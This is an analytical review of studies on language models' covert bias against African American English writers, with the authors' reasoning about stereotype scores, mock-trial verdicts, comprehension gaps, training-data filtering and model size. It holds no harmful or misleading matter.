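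Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, and each was enough for a model to produce these associations without a whole tweet in the dialect. Besides habitual *be*, *finna*, *chattin* and *she sing*, they tested *ain't*, a missing *is* or *are*, *been* without *has* or *have*, and *stay* for something a person does constantly.

Habitual *be* had the strongest effect and is one of the most recognisable features of AAE, which suggests that the models are responding to the dialect itself. But many people who don't speak AAE say *ain't* or drop the *g* in *chatting*, so a penalty for those features would affect them too.

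More AAE features strengthened the effect in every model. GPT3.5's stereotype strength was 0.072 for sentences with one feature and 0.174 for sentences with at least three, so the stereotypical adjectives were about 7 percent and 19 percent more probable, respectively, relative to the others. RoBERTa's score rose from 0.034 to 0.103, GPT2's from 0.028 to 0.062 and T5's from 0.017 to 0.032. Earlier studies found that people also perceive a speaker as more stereotypical when the speech contains more AAE features. These results suggest that a model would still penalise the many people who mix AAE with SAE, but less than someone who writes only in AAE.

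### Verdicts in mock trials

Hofmann and colleagues then had the models judge imaginary defendants. In one experiment, the models chose between *convicted* and *acquitted* for a person accused of an unspecified crime. In another, they chose between *life* and *death* for a person who had committed first-degree murder. Both experiments also had versions with the pronouns *she* and *they*. The only evidence in each case was one of the same tweets as before, such as a remark about bad dreams.

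| Model | Convictions, AAE (%) | Convictions, SAE (%) | Death sentences, AAE (%) | Death sentences, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Overall, AAE raised convictions by about 11 percent and death sentences by about 21 percent. T5 has no conviction results because its vocabulary lacks the words for the two verdicts.

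The conviction and death sentence rates themselves mean very little, because the tweets have nothing to do with a crime and no verdict is correct. Only the difference between the dialects is informative. Given the same AAE tweets, the four sizes of GPT2 convicted 37, 83, 94 and 56 percent of defendants, from smallest to largest. The models also tended to choose death more often for women than for men, whereas US courts very rarely sentence women to death.

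T5 shows almost no difference in death sentences overall because its versions differ in opposite directions. The base version, with about 220 million parameters, chose death for 11.1 percent of AAE writers and 16.5 percent of SAE writers. The largest version chose it for 4.1 percent of AAE writers and 1.1 percent of SAE writers. The smaller RoBERTa also chose death more often for SAE writers (28.8 percent) than for AAE writers (24.6 percent). Hofmann and colleagues connect these two reversals with small model size, but small size can't explain why the largest GPT2 convicted AAE and SAE writers equally often.

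The overall figures also combine the paired and unpaired tweets.

| Tweets | Convictions, AAE (%) | Convictions, SAE (%) | Death sentences, AAE (%) | Death sentences, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 67.6 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 24.3 |
| Unpaired | 70.9 | 68.2 | 28.4 | 19.9 |

When the texts in both dialects have the same meaning, the gap between dialects in death sentences is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 overall, and the gap in convictions is 8.5 points, compared with 6.6 overall. The well-known death sentence figures therefore overstate the effect of dialect alone, and the conviction figures understate it.

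The trials are best understood as a test of whether the models' associations with AAE carry over from adjectives to decisions, which they did in most of the models. Hofmann and colleagues oppose using language models to predict verdicts, and no court is proposing to sentence people based on their tweets.

### Ratings from newer models

GPT4, the newest model in those experiments, dates from 2023. Kondapally and colleagues tested three later models: Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0-mini. All three had further training after the text-prediction stage to make them helpful and discourage racist output. The models rated 12 traits from 1 to 5, in six opposite pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. The researchers ran each prompt five times and used the most common score.

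When the models rated one tweet at a time, all three scored SAE tweets higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. Most of the effects were modest. By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in every model, while for determination it was below 0.2. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, d was below 0.5 on nine of the 12 traits.

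The gaps mostly widened when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. These are some of the mean scores from that test.

| Trait | LLaMA-3.1-8B, SAE | LLaMA-3.1-8B, AAE | GPT-4.0-mini, SAE | GPT-4.0-mini, AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE | DeepSeek-V3, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.22 | 1.84 | 3.24 |
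| Unsophistication | 2.03 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.70 | 4.11 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.96 | 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

DeepSeek-V3 changed the most. When it rated tweets separately, d was above 0.5 for two thirds of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the effect was large for every trait except determination.

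Some of the published figures for GPT-4.0-mini look wrong. In the table above, it rated the SAE tweets as more incoherent, but Kondapally and colleagues write that it gave SAE lower scores on negative traits. Its mean aggression score for SAE tweets, which the table leaves out, is 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be at most 0.87 when the mean is 1.20. The other two models' results don't have these problems.

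For LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, the largest gaps are in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. These are partly judgements of style, and a model might reasonably treat "articulate" as meaning "close to standard written English". In one example pair, the AAE version begins *He up stairs right now* and the SAE version *He is upstairs right now*. The model gave both versions a 3 for intelligence and a 5 for politeness, but for incoherence it gave the AAE version a 5 and the SAE version a 2. The gaps in stupidity and laziness are smaller, but they appear in all three models and are harder to excuse, because leaving out *is* is not evidence that someone is lazy.

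Ratings of AAE were also less stable. Over five runs, DeepSeek-V3's intelligence ratings had a consistency score of 0.71 for SAE tweets and 0.56 for AAE tweets. A person who writes in AAE could therefore get ratings that are lower on average and more arbitrary.

### Does comparison make the bias worse?

The gap is likely to be larger when a model compares two tweets side by side, because tweets with the same meaning differ almost only in dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also cite Hawon Jeong and others, who found that language models acting as evaluators show stronger biases when they compare two texts than when they score each one separately.

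However, the two tests differ in wording as well as in the number of tweets. Both prompts are about content, but the answer form for pairs has the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", so a model may be rating the writers instead. This could explain some of the increase, especially for traits like laziness that describe people better than text.

The set of tweets that LLaMA-3.1-8B rated also changed. The model refused only 11 percent of the prompts with two tweets, a much lower rate than for prompts with one. If the tweets it refused to rate alone were mostly rude or offensive, the side-by-side results include many such tweets that are missing from the single ratings.

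Kondapally and colleagues repeated the tests with two other LLaMA versions, which they list as LLaMA 3-8B and LLaMA 3.2-8B. Both favoured SAE on the same traits as LLaMA-3.1-8B, but their side-by-side effects were smaller, and comparison did not consistently increase the bias. All the models were biased in the same direction, but the finding that comparison amplifies dialect bias is strongest for DeepSeek-V3 and may not hold for every model.

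### Naming the race and naming the dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that most models gave more favorable answers when a prompt named the group. Kondapally and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that naming the dialect often amplifies the bias. They added labels such as *This is a tweet written in AAVE* to their prompts (AAVE, or African American Vernacular English, is their term for AAE).

Kondapally and colleagues' results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They write that the labels intensified bias in all models and traits, but when the models rated one tweet at a time, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B were less biased with the label than without it. The label clearly increased bias only in the side-by-side test, for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, where the effects were large for nearly every trait. Even there, part of the gap could be a preference for whichever tweet comes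 first, because the published prompt puts the SAE tweet before the AAE tweet and they do not report swapping them.

One possible explanation for the remaining disagreement is that *black* names a race, while *AAVE* names a way of writing. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about overt racism and remove much of it by filtering training data and, more recently, by training on human feedback. Nobody has made a similar effort for dialect. On this account, models have been trained to avoid insulting Black people as a group, but not to avoid disparaging how some of them write. Many people who would never openly rank races are comfortable ranking dialects, so the training text probably contains plenty of such rankings. The German study by Bui and colleagues fits this explanation, because the models it tested also showed more bias when a prompt named the dialect than when it contained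 dialect text.

But the label in the English study, *AAVE*, also names a race. It stands for *African American* Vernacular English, and a model that can use the label has almost certainly learned what the letters mean. If naming a race were enough to reduce a model's bias, the label should have reduced it in both tests. Instead, the label was associated with less bias in two models' single ratings and more bias in two models' comparisons. The difference between race and dialect can't explain that reversal, since both tests used the same label.

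The studies also measured different things. The overt prompts that Hofmann and colleagues used contained no writing. Their results show that models produce kinder adjectives for the word *black* alone than for AAE text alone, but not that stating a writer's race would lead to kinder adjectives for an AAE tweet. Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added a label, so the model could respond to both. They also used different models, which scored content instead of producing adjectives for people.

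A more plausible explanation for the reversal is that models interpret the label differently in the two tests. With a single tweet, a model may use the label to attribute unusual grammar to a dialect rather than to mistakes. When the other tweet is labeled *Standard American English*, the model may instead infer that one version is correct and the other is not. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give the same models the same tweets with no label, with the writer's race, with *AAVE*, and with a dialect name that doesn't mention an ethnic group. They would need to test single tweets and pairs, with the pairs in both orders. Without such a test, the two studies give no good reason to believe that either kind of label reliably reduces bias against AAE writers.

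### Race or prestige?

Comparing AAE with SAE cannot show whether a model is reacting to race or to social status, because AAE is both associated with Black speakers and low in prestige. To separate the two, Chowdhury Abdullah and his supervisor Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, added Nigerian Standard English, which has high status in Nigeria, and Nigerian Pidgin, which has much less. According to Smith, they presented the work in October 2026 at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, where it won a best paper award.

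In the study described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models evaluated each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, using positive adjectives such as *reliable*, *trustworthy* and *capable* and negative ones such as *shady*, *corrupt* and *unstable*. The study produced more than half a million scores, or roughly 16 for each of the 31,200 combinations of sentence group, variety, role and model.

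People may tolerate someone at a distance and still not want to live with them. Abdullah and Orji used the three roles to test whether the models' bias also changes as the relationship gets closer, which the earlier experiments had not tested. A tenant lives in the landlord's building, a neighbour lives next door and a roommate shares the kitchen. Housing was a natural choice because of the telephone experiments with landlords. Smith quotes Abdullah on AI tools that companies are already proposing for rental platforms.

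If the models respond mainly to race, they should rate AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, which all have mostly Black speakers, below SAE. If they respond mainly to prestige, they should rate Nigerian Standard English about the same as SAE, and AAE and Nigerian Pidgin lower. They may also respond to both, in which case they should rate Nigerian Standard English somewhat below SAE and the other two lower still.

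Dalhousie News reports that the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes. That extends the evidence for covert bias beyond tweets and to ten more models, but it is compatible with any of these explanations. Even a clear ranking of the four varieties would leave some doubt about the cause. Nigerian Standard English is much closer to SAE in grammar and vocabulary than Nigerian Pidgin is, so a model that penalised any departure from SAE would produce the same ranking as one that responded to prestige. A model might also fail to recognise Nigerian Standard English as Nigerian in a short sentence, and then a good rating would not be evidence of how it treats Black speakers. Words like *shady* and *corrupt* may also reflect a separate stereotype about Nigerians and fraud. Orji's statement that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else" is therefore too strong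 a claim about the cause, even if the sentences match perfectly in meaning.

The English of Nigerian newsreaders has high status in Nigeria, but a model trained mostly on American and British text may treat it as substandard. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, tested GPT-4 on the Nigerian English of educated speakers, government and the national news. He gave it four texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version, and asked it to rate their professionalism from 1 to 10. GPT-4 scored the Nigerian versions significantly lower and described some of their local features as errors. But with only four texts, the result could depend heavily on the wording of each one.

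## How well models understand dialect text

Researchers measure the comprehension gap by asking a model questions with known answers in both dialects. Models get more of them wrong in AAE. Their accuracy is usually a few percentage points lower, and this gap has persisted in newer models.

### The same problems in two dialects

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing tests in AAE. Their benchmark, ReDial, contains 314 programming tasks, 300 mathematics problems, 362 logic questions and 240 planning questions. A typical planning question is how long a job takes when some of its steps can run at the same time. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming tasks. Other AAE speakers checked that each version sounded natural,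 and people who don't speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024, all of them now old. On average, the models solved 59.7 percent of the problems in SAE and 52.9 percent in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent. Its o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 89.2 to 86.6 percent. (The headings for mathematics and logic seem to be swapped in the published results, because the overall scores only add up if the "mathematics" column covers the 362 logic questions.)

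GPT-4o's overall drop overstates how poorly it understood AAE. About four fifths of the net loss came from planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it solved 66.2 percent of the same planning questions in AAE, so it must have been able to understand most of them.

Unfamiliar text alone does not explain the lower scores on AAE. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until they were harder for the models to predict than the AAE versions. The two larger models in this test, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still scored lower on the AAE versions than on the SAE problems with errors. Using rules to insert AAE grammar also lowered scores, but by less than the human rewriting did.

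Some of the trouble came from whole phrases. GPT-4o plainly misread AAE when it took *you gon' write a python function*, followed by a name for the function, as a general statement and missed that it was supposed to use the name. Another case is less clear. The AAE version of a problem had "wrap it up" where the SAE version had "encode the answer", which is more specific in any dialect. Part of the gap may therefore come from casual wording, and casual rewrites by SAE speakers would be a better comparison than typing errors.

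### Looking for the source of the gap

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for differences between dialects at each stage of building and using a language model. Yang first removed duplicates from ReDial and fixed corrupted questions, which left 1,200 pairs. Yang also used the 2,019 pairs of tweets from matched guise probing, and checked whether each pair matched in meaning with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two versions of a tweet scored 0.92 on average and unrelated texts 0.41.

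The first difference arises when software splits text into tokens. A common word like *building* may be one token, while *buildin'* may become three (*build*, *in* and the apostrophe). In the tweets, AAE needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE, or about 70 more in a text of 1,000 words. That makes AAE slightly more expensive to process, since companies often charge by the token. In a separate set of texts, however, Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than SAE.

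To test whether the splitting causes wrong answers, Yang gave nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters the ReDial text one character at a time, so that *buildin'* and *building* were both split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way software splits AAE words during use therefore can't explain much of the lost accuracy. However, these models were all trained on text split in the usual way, so the splitting might still have done some damage during training.

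Prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was higher on AAE text than on SAE text in all nine base models (those without later training on instructions or human feedback). The gap averaged 0.56 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The average gap corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high (e^0.56). If a model's uncertainty on the SAE text were equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, its uncertainty on the AAE text would be equivalent to a choice among 17 or 18.

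### Do models learn differently from AAE?

During training, each text yields a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter to make that text more probable. Yang compared the gradients of different texts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in an SAE problem had about the same effect as rewriting it in AAE, giving a similarity of 0.36 to the original.

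The measurement does not establish Yang's conclusion that models find AAE content harder to learn from than unrelated SAE content. A gradient's direction depends on the words and grammar a text would teach the model, as well as the facts. Even a model that understood both dialects equally well would therefore need different adjustments to predict *he be runnin'* and *he usually runs*. The similarity between gradients also had almost no overall correlation (−0.013) with whether a model solved the problem in both dialects, so it does little to explain the wrong answers.

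Yang also tested ten reward models, the models that score answers during human feedback training. Each one scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE problem and once after the AAE problem. Of the eight whose scores differed significantly, five scored the answer higher after the SAE problem and three after the AAE problem. The direction also varied by task, with higher scores after SAE problems for programming and after AAE problems for logic and planning.

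In another test, the reward models scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those that occurred only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those that occurred only in SAE texts. This result is weak evidence about dialect, because words like *wanna* and *Calculate* make no sense as answers.

These results do not show a consistent push towards SAE. The scores for whole problems are also a poor test for one, because the dialect was in the question. In human feedback training, a language model learns mostly from how answers to the same question rank against each other. If every answer to an AAE question lost half a point, the ranking would stay the same. A reward model's preference between AAE and SAE answers would matter much more.

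### Worse than noise

In Yang's study, putting the ReDial problems into AAE lowered the accuracy of nine small models by an average of 3.09 percentage points, while adding random noise or translating the problems into another language lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Yet the models' internal representations of the SAE originals were closer to those of the AAE versions than to those of the noisy or translated ones. A model can evidently process two texts in a similar way and still get one of them wrong.

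This agrees with the typing-error test by Lin and colleagues, which also showed that AAE is harder for models than its unfamiliarity would suggest. But both studies rely on the same human rewrites, so any vagueness in the rewrites would affect both.

Yang argues that the disadvantage accumulates at every stage of building a model, but the evidence shows only that dialects differ at every stage. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show how much any one stage lowers accuracy. Measuring that would require training models that differ only in, say, the tokenizer or the amount of AAE text. The results on loss, gradients and character-by-character reading come from models with at most 12 billion parameters. A program generated the Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean texts by rule, so the comparison of token counts may not hold for what speakers of those dialects write.

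### Larger models and the remaining gap

Yang also ran the repaired ReDial on larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are the scores when the models reasoned step by step. The last column shows how many more wrong answers each model gave in AAE than in SAE.

| Model | Correct, SAE (%) | Correct, AAE (%) | Gap (points) | Extra errors in AAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35 |
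| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Qwen-3, larger | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 57 |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 13 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 12 |

(Yang gives the size of the larger Qwen model as 27 billion parameters in the results and 32 billion in the list of models.)

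GPT-5.5 solved 88 percent of the AAE problems, so it understands the dialect well, but it still solved about 37 fewer problems in AAE than in SAE. In three of the four families, the larger model had a smaller gap in percentage points, but in the Qwen family the gap nearly tripled. The last column is less encouraging, because GPT-5.5 made over a third more errors in AAE than in SAE, though it made few in either.

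Whether a model has improved for AAE speakers therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in SAE and 50 in AAE, while a larger one answers 90 and 80. AAE speakers get 30 more correct answers from the larger model, but the gap between them and SAE speakers is still 10 questions. Measured by the ratio of errors, AAE speakers have fallen further behind, because they get 25% more wrong answers than SAE speakers from the small model (50 versus 40) and twice as many from the larger one (20 versus 10).

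Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predict AAE better than smaller ones. The same distinction explains how they can do so without closing the gap to SAE, since they also get better at SAE. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity on ReDial for two models from the same family.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, SAE | Perplexity, AAE | AAE divided by SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 7.1 | 15.9 | 2.24 |
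| Phi-3-Medium | 14 billion | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.12 |

Perplexity fell more on AAE (by 3.4) than on SAE (by 1.2), but the ratio between the two perplexities hardly changed. The larger model still predicted AAE much less well than the smaller model predicted SAE.

The average over all test texts can improve steadily while one group stays behind. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 255 models with different amounts of computing power and tracked the gaps between kinds of text as well as the overall error.

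*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that larger models are also better at classifying and writing dialects, but that even the largest lean towards the varieties with the most training text. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly labelled Canadian English only 33 percent of the time and called it American 31 percent of the time. Canadian English is hardly stigmatised, so a model can handle a variety poorly just because it resembles a more common one.

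All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (14 to 70 billion parameters) predicted SAE continuations of a tweet more easily than AAE ones, even when the tweet began in AAE. Before any steering towards AAE, Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest perplexity on AAE continuations (67.7), but this was more than four times its perplexity on SAE ones (15.5). Gemma-3-27B was worse at predicting both (133.4 and 56.3), but its AAE perplexity was only 2.4 times its SAE perplexity. These ratios probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the AAE continuations came from real tweets, while Google's Gemini wrote the SAE ones in tidy sentences that are likely to be easier to predict.

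### Writing AAE

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models that recognise AAE also use it. A linguist marked five grammatical features, such as habitual *be* and negative concord, in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified these features with an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of real features that a model finds with the share of its finds that are real, and a perfect score is 1. With reasoning off, the score was 0.69, mostly because the model marked features that weren't there.

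The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation, from a prompt that did not mention dialect. At least one of the five features appeared in 7.1 percent of Gemini's turns without reasoning and 5.0 percent with it, compared with 14 percent of the 100 turns that people had spoken. Reasoning made Gemini much better at recognising AAE but no more likely to use it.

Answering in SAE is not necessarily a flaw in a chatbot. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier work in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. Switching to SAE matters more when a model continues or edits someone's own writing, because it can replace the person's voice.

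When a prompt does ask for AAE, models often get the grammar wrong. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write many tweets in AAE and compared them with real tweets from 2013. The table shows how many times each feature appeared per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
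|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Missing *is* or *are* | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| *Done* for a completed action (*I done lost my wallet*) | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| *Ain't* | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

Dunlap and McCoy say the models generally underuse dialect features. That fits Gemma, but Llama used *ain't* more than three times as often as people did and habitual *be* only a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used habitual *be* twice as often as people. The models also put the features in different places than people did. People often used habitual *be* after *he* or *she*, but by Dunlap and McCoy's count none of the models did so in the tweets.

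Small differences in these counts are unreliable. The software that detected the features was at least 96 percent accurate on a hand-checked sample, but that figure means little for rare features. If habitual *be* occurs in 44 of 10,000 sentences, a program that never detected it would be more than 99 percent accurate. However, detection errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as Llama's use of *ain't*.

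Dunlap and McCoy also had the models write long interviews in the voice of an African American from a particular city. They read ten from each model and found many stories about absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as the way out. The published prompt for these interviews includes the speaker's race but no instruction to use AAE, so the stereotypes are a response to race rather than dialect. The models' writing was still more positive in tone than the human texts. Hofmann and colleagues' overt test similarly produced mostly flattering adjectives, but here the positive tone came with a stereotyped life story.

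### How little AAE is in the training data

Models have few chances to learn how people really use AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 large collections of training text with software that estimates whether a document is in AAE. The estimated share was between 0.007 and 0.18 percent in most of them, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. In C4, which was used to train T5, it was about one document in 1,300.

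Even these figures probably overstate how many documents are written mainly in AAE. Three AAE speakers checked samples from C4 and found AAE features in fewer than half of the documents the software had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. But the software will also have missed AAE quoted inside documents mostly in SAE, such as dialogue in a novel.

Filtering makes AAE rarer. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. Deas and colleagues compared the collection with and without this step and found that it removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those flagged as AAE, which fell from 447,032 to 280,604. It also changed which grammatical features were most common in the remaining AAE, and sentences like *he running* became much rarer.

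Newer filters use models to score a text's language, quality or toxicity. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web pages, and 13 gave lower average scores to AAE than to the English associated with white Americans. Some of this difference may come from subject matter, since the AAE pages included many song lyrics. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation than to AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online, so changing the filters alone would not give models much everyday AAE.

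The AAE text that survives the filters is often a poor guide to the dialect. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in C4 shared passages with hip hop lyrics. The AAE speakers judged that 51 percent of the texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be by a human, and others came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements. The speakers also judged about a quarter of the texts to be stereotyping, but they hardly ever agreed on which ones, so that figure is much less reliable.

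This scarcity may explain why models get better at AAE without catching up. Dolma, a collection about seven times the size of C4, has 11 times as many AAE documents, which gives a model far more of the dialect to learn from. But AAE still makes up only 0.12 percent of Dolma, which also has much more SAE than C4. To find out how much of the gap the scarcity causes, researchers would need to train the same model several times with different shares of AAE and test each version in both dialects.

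## Whether the bias grows with model size

Larger models handle AAE better than smaller ones, although the comprehension gap persists. Hofmann and colleagues found that the larger models in their study showed less prejudice when a prompt named Black people, but more prejudice against people who wrote in AAE. If that holds in general, building bigger models will make this bias worse even as their comprehension improves. But the trend in Hofmann and colleagues' data depends heavily on one model, and a later study of German dialects provides better evidence.

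### Eleven models in four size classes

Hofmann and colleagues sorted the 11 model versions other than GPT4 into four size classes, divided at 150 million, 350 million and 10 billion parameters. In the table, covert strength is the stereotype strength for AAE text compared with SAE text, and overt strength is the same measure for the word *black* compared with *white*.

| Model | Parameters | Size class | Perplexity, AAE | Perplexity, SAE | Covert strength | Overt strength |
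|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 base | 120 million | small | 460.0 | 140.9 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT2 medium | 350 million | medium | 353.3 | 112.8 | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| GPT2 large | 770 million | large | 310.7 | 100.0 | 0.105 | −0.006 |
| GPT2 xl | 1.6 billion | large | 296.3 | 95.7 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa base | 130 million | small | 80.4 | 16.9 | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa large | 360 million | large | 44.8 | 12.3 | 0.166 | −0.090 |
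| T5 small | 60 million | small | 89.3 | 31.9 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5 base | 220 million | medium | 42.0 | 15.5 | 0.074 | −0.002 |
| T5 large | 770 million | large | 27.9 | 11.3 | 0.073 | −0.011 |
| T5 3b | 2.8 billion | large | 20.9 | 10.0 | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| GPT3.5 | 180 billion | very large | 267.5 | 143.0 | 0.187 | −0.119 |

The preprint gives RoBERTa's sizes as 1.3 and 3.6 million parameters, evidently a misprint for 130 and 360 million. RoBERTa and T5 fill in blanks, so their figures are pseudo-perplexities, which come from hiding one word at a time and predicting it. Comparing these with the GPT figures would be meaningless.

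Within each model family, perplexity on AAE falls as the models get larger. The average covert strength rises from 0.070 in the small class to 0.082, 0.109 and 0.187 in the successively larger classes, while the average overt strength falls from 0.025 to −0.021, −0.031 and −0.119.

### How much depends on GPT3.5

GPT3.5 is the only model in the very large class. It has more than 60 times as many parameters as the next largest model, and it is the only one of the 11 that was trained with human feedback. The jump at the top of the range could therefore come from size, human feedback or anything else OpenAI changed.

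GPT3 helps separate the effect of size from that of human feedback training, because it is about as large as GPT3.5 but had no such training. It scored 0.153 for covert bias and 0.135 for overt bias. If it replaced GPT3.5 in the comparison, covert bias would still rise in the very large class, though by less, but that class would have the highest overt score instead of the lowest. The drop in overt bias is therefore not an effect of size, although Hofmann and colleagues present it as one. GPT3 also scored lower on covert bias than RoBERTa large, which has nearly 500 times fewer parameters.

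GPT3.5 is also an odd example of a more capable model. Its perplexity on SAE tweets, 143.0, is slightly worse than the smallest GPT2's, and its perplexity on AAE is only 10 percent better than GPT2 xl's. This may be because human feedback training moves a model away from imitating web text. The standard deviation on SAE is 480, so a few tweets with very high perplexities may also have raised the average. Either way, perplexity is weak evidence of how well GPT3.5 understands AAE.

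Without GPT3.5, the trend across size classes depends on the cutoff between medium and large models. RoBERTa large, which has the second-highest covert strength, has 360 million parameters, just enough to put it in the large class. If the cutoff were 400 million, average covert strength would fall from 0.110 in the medium class to 0.095 in the large class. The rank correlation between size and covert strength is about 0.5 for all 11 models, but only about 0.1 without the smallest (T5 small) and the largest (GPT3.5).

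Differences between families obscure any effect of size in those figures, so each family is better considered separately. RoBERTa's covert strength rose by 0.048 from the smaller version to the larger. T5's rose from almost nothing in its smallest version to 0.113, though much of that increase came between the smallest version and the next. GPT2 shows no lasting growth. Its largest version has 13 times as many parameters as its smallest and a perplexity on AAE more than a third lower, yet their covert strengths are 0.089 and 0.087.

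None of the three model families became less biased overall as model size increased, so the results are good evidence that size alone did not remove the bias from these models. They are much weaker evidence that size increased it, because only two of the families show a clear increase in bias and none has a version with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Bias or sharper predictions?

Stereotype strength could also grow for a reason that has little to do with stereotypes. A language model first calculates a raw score *z* for every word and then converts the scores into probabilities. Larger models often make sharper predictions, with more of the probability on a few words. A simple way to represent this is to multiply every raw score by a number *k*:

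P(word) = e^(k × z) / (sum of e^(k × z) over all words)

The log ratio for a word is then

log [ P(word after AAE) / P(word after SAE) ] = k × (z after AAE − z after SAE) − c

where *c* is the same for every word. Stereotype strength subtracts the average log ratio of one set of adjectives from that of another, so *c* cancels and *k* remains. If *k* doubles, stereotype strength doubles. A model with a strength of 0.09 would then reach 0.18, which is almost the whole difference between GPT2 and GPT3.5, without any change in which words it prefers.

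Hofmann and colleagues prove that the association score doesn't depend on how common a word is, but their proof doesn't cover how sharply the model reacts to a text. GPT3.5's scores vary much more from prompt to prompt than GPT2's. Sharper predictions would produce this variation, but it could have other causes.

The mock trials partly test whether sharpness explains the difference between models, because multiplying the raw scores by *k* never changes which verdict has the higher ratio. The gap in convictions between AAE and SAE was 18.0 percentage points for GPT3.5 and 3.7 for GPT2, so sharpness can't fully explain the difference. But the gaps in death sentences were almost the same, at 10.8 and 10.2 points.

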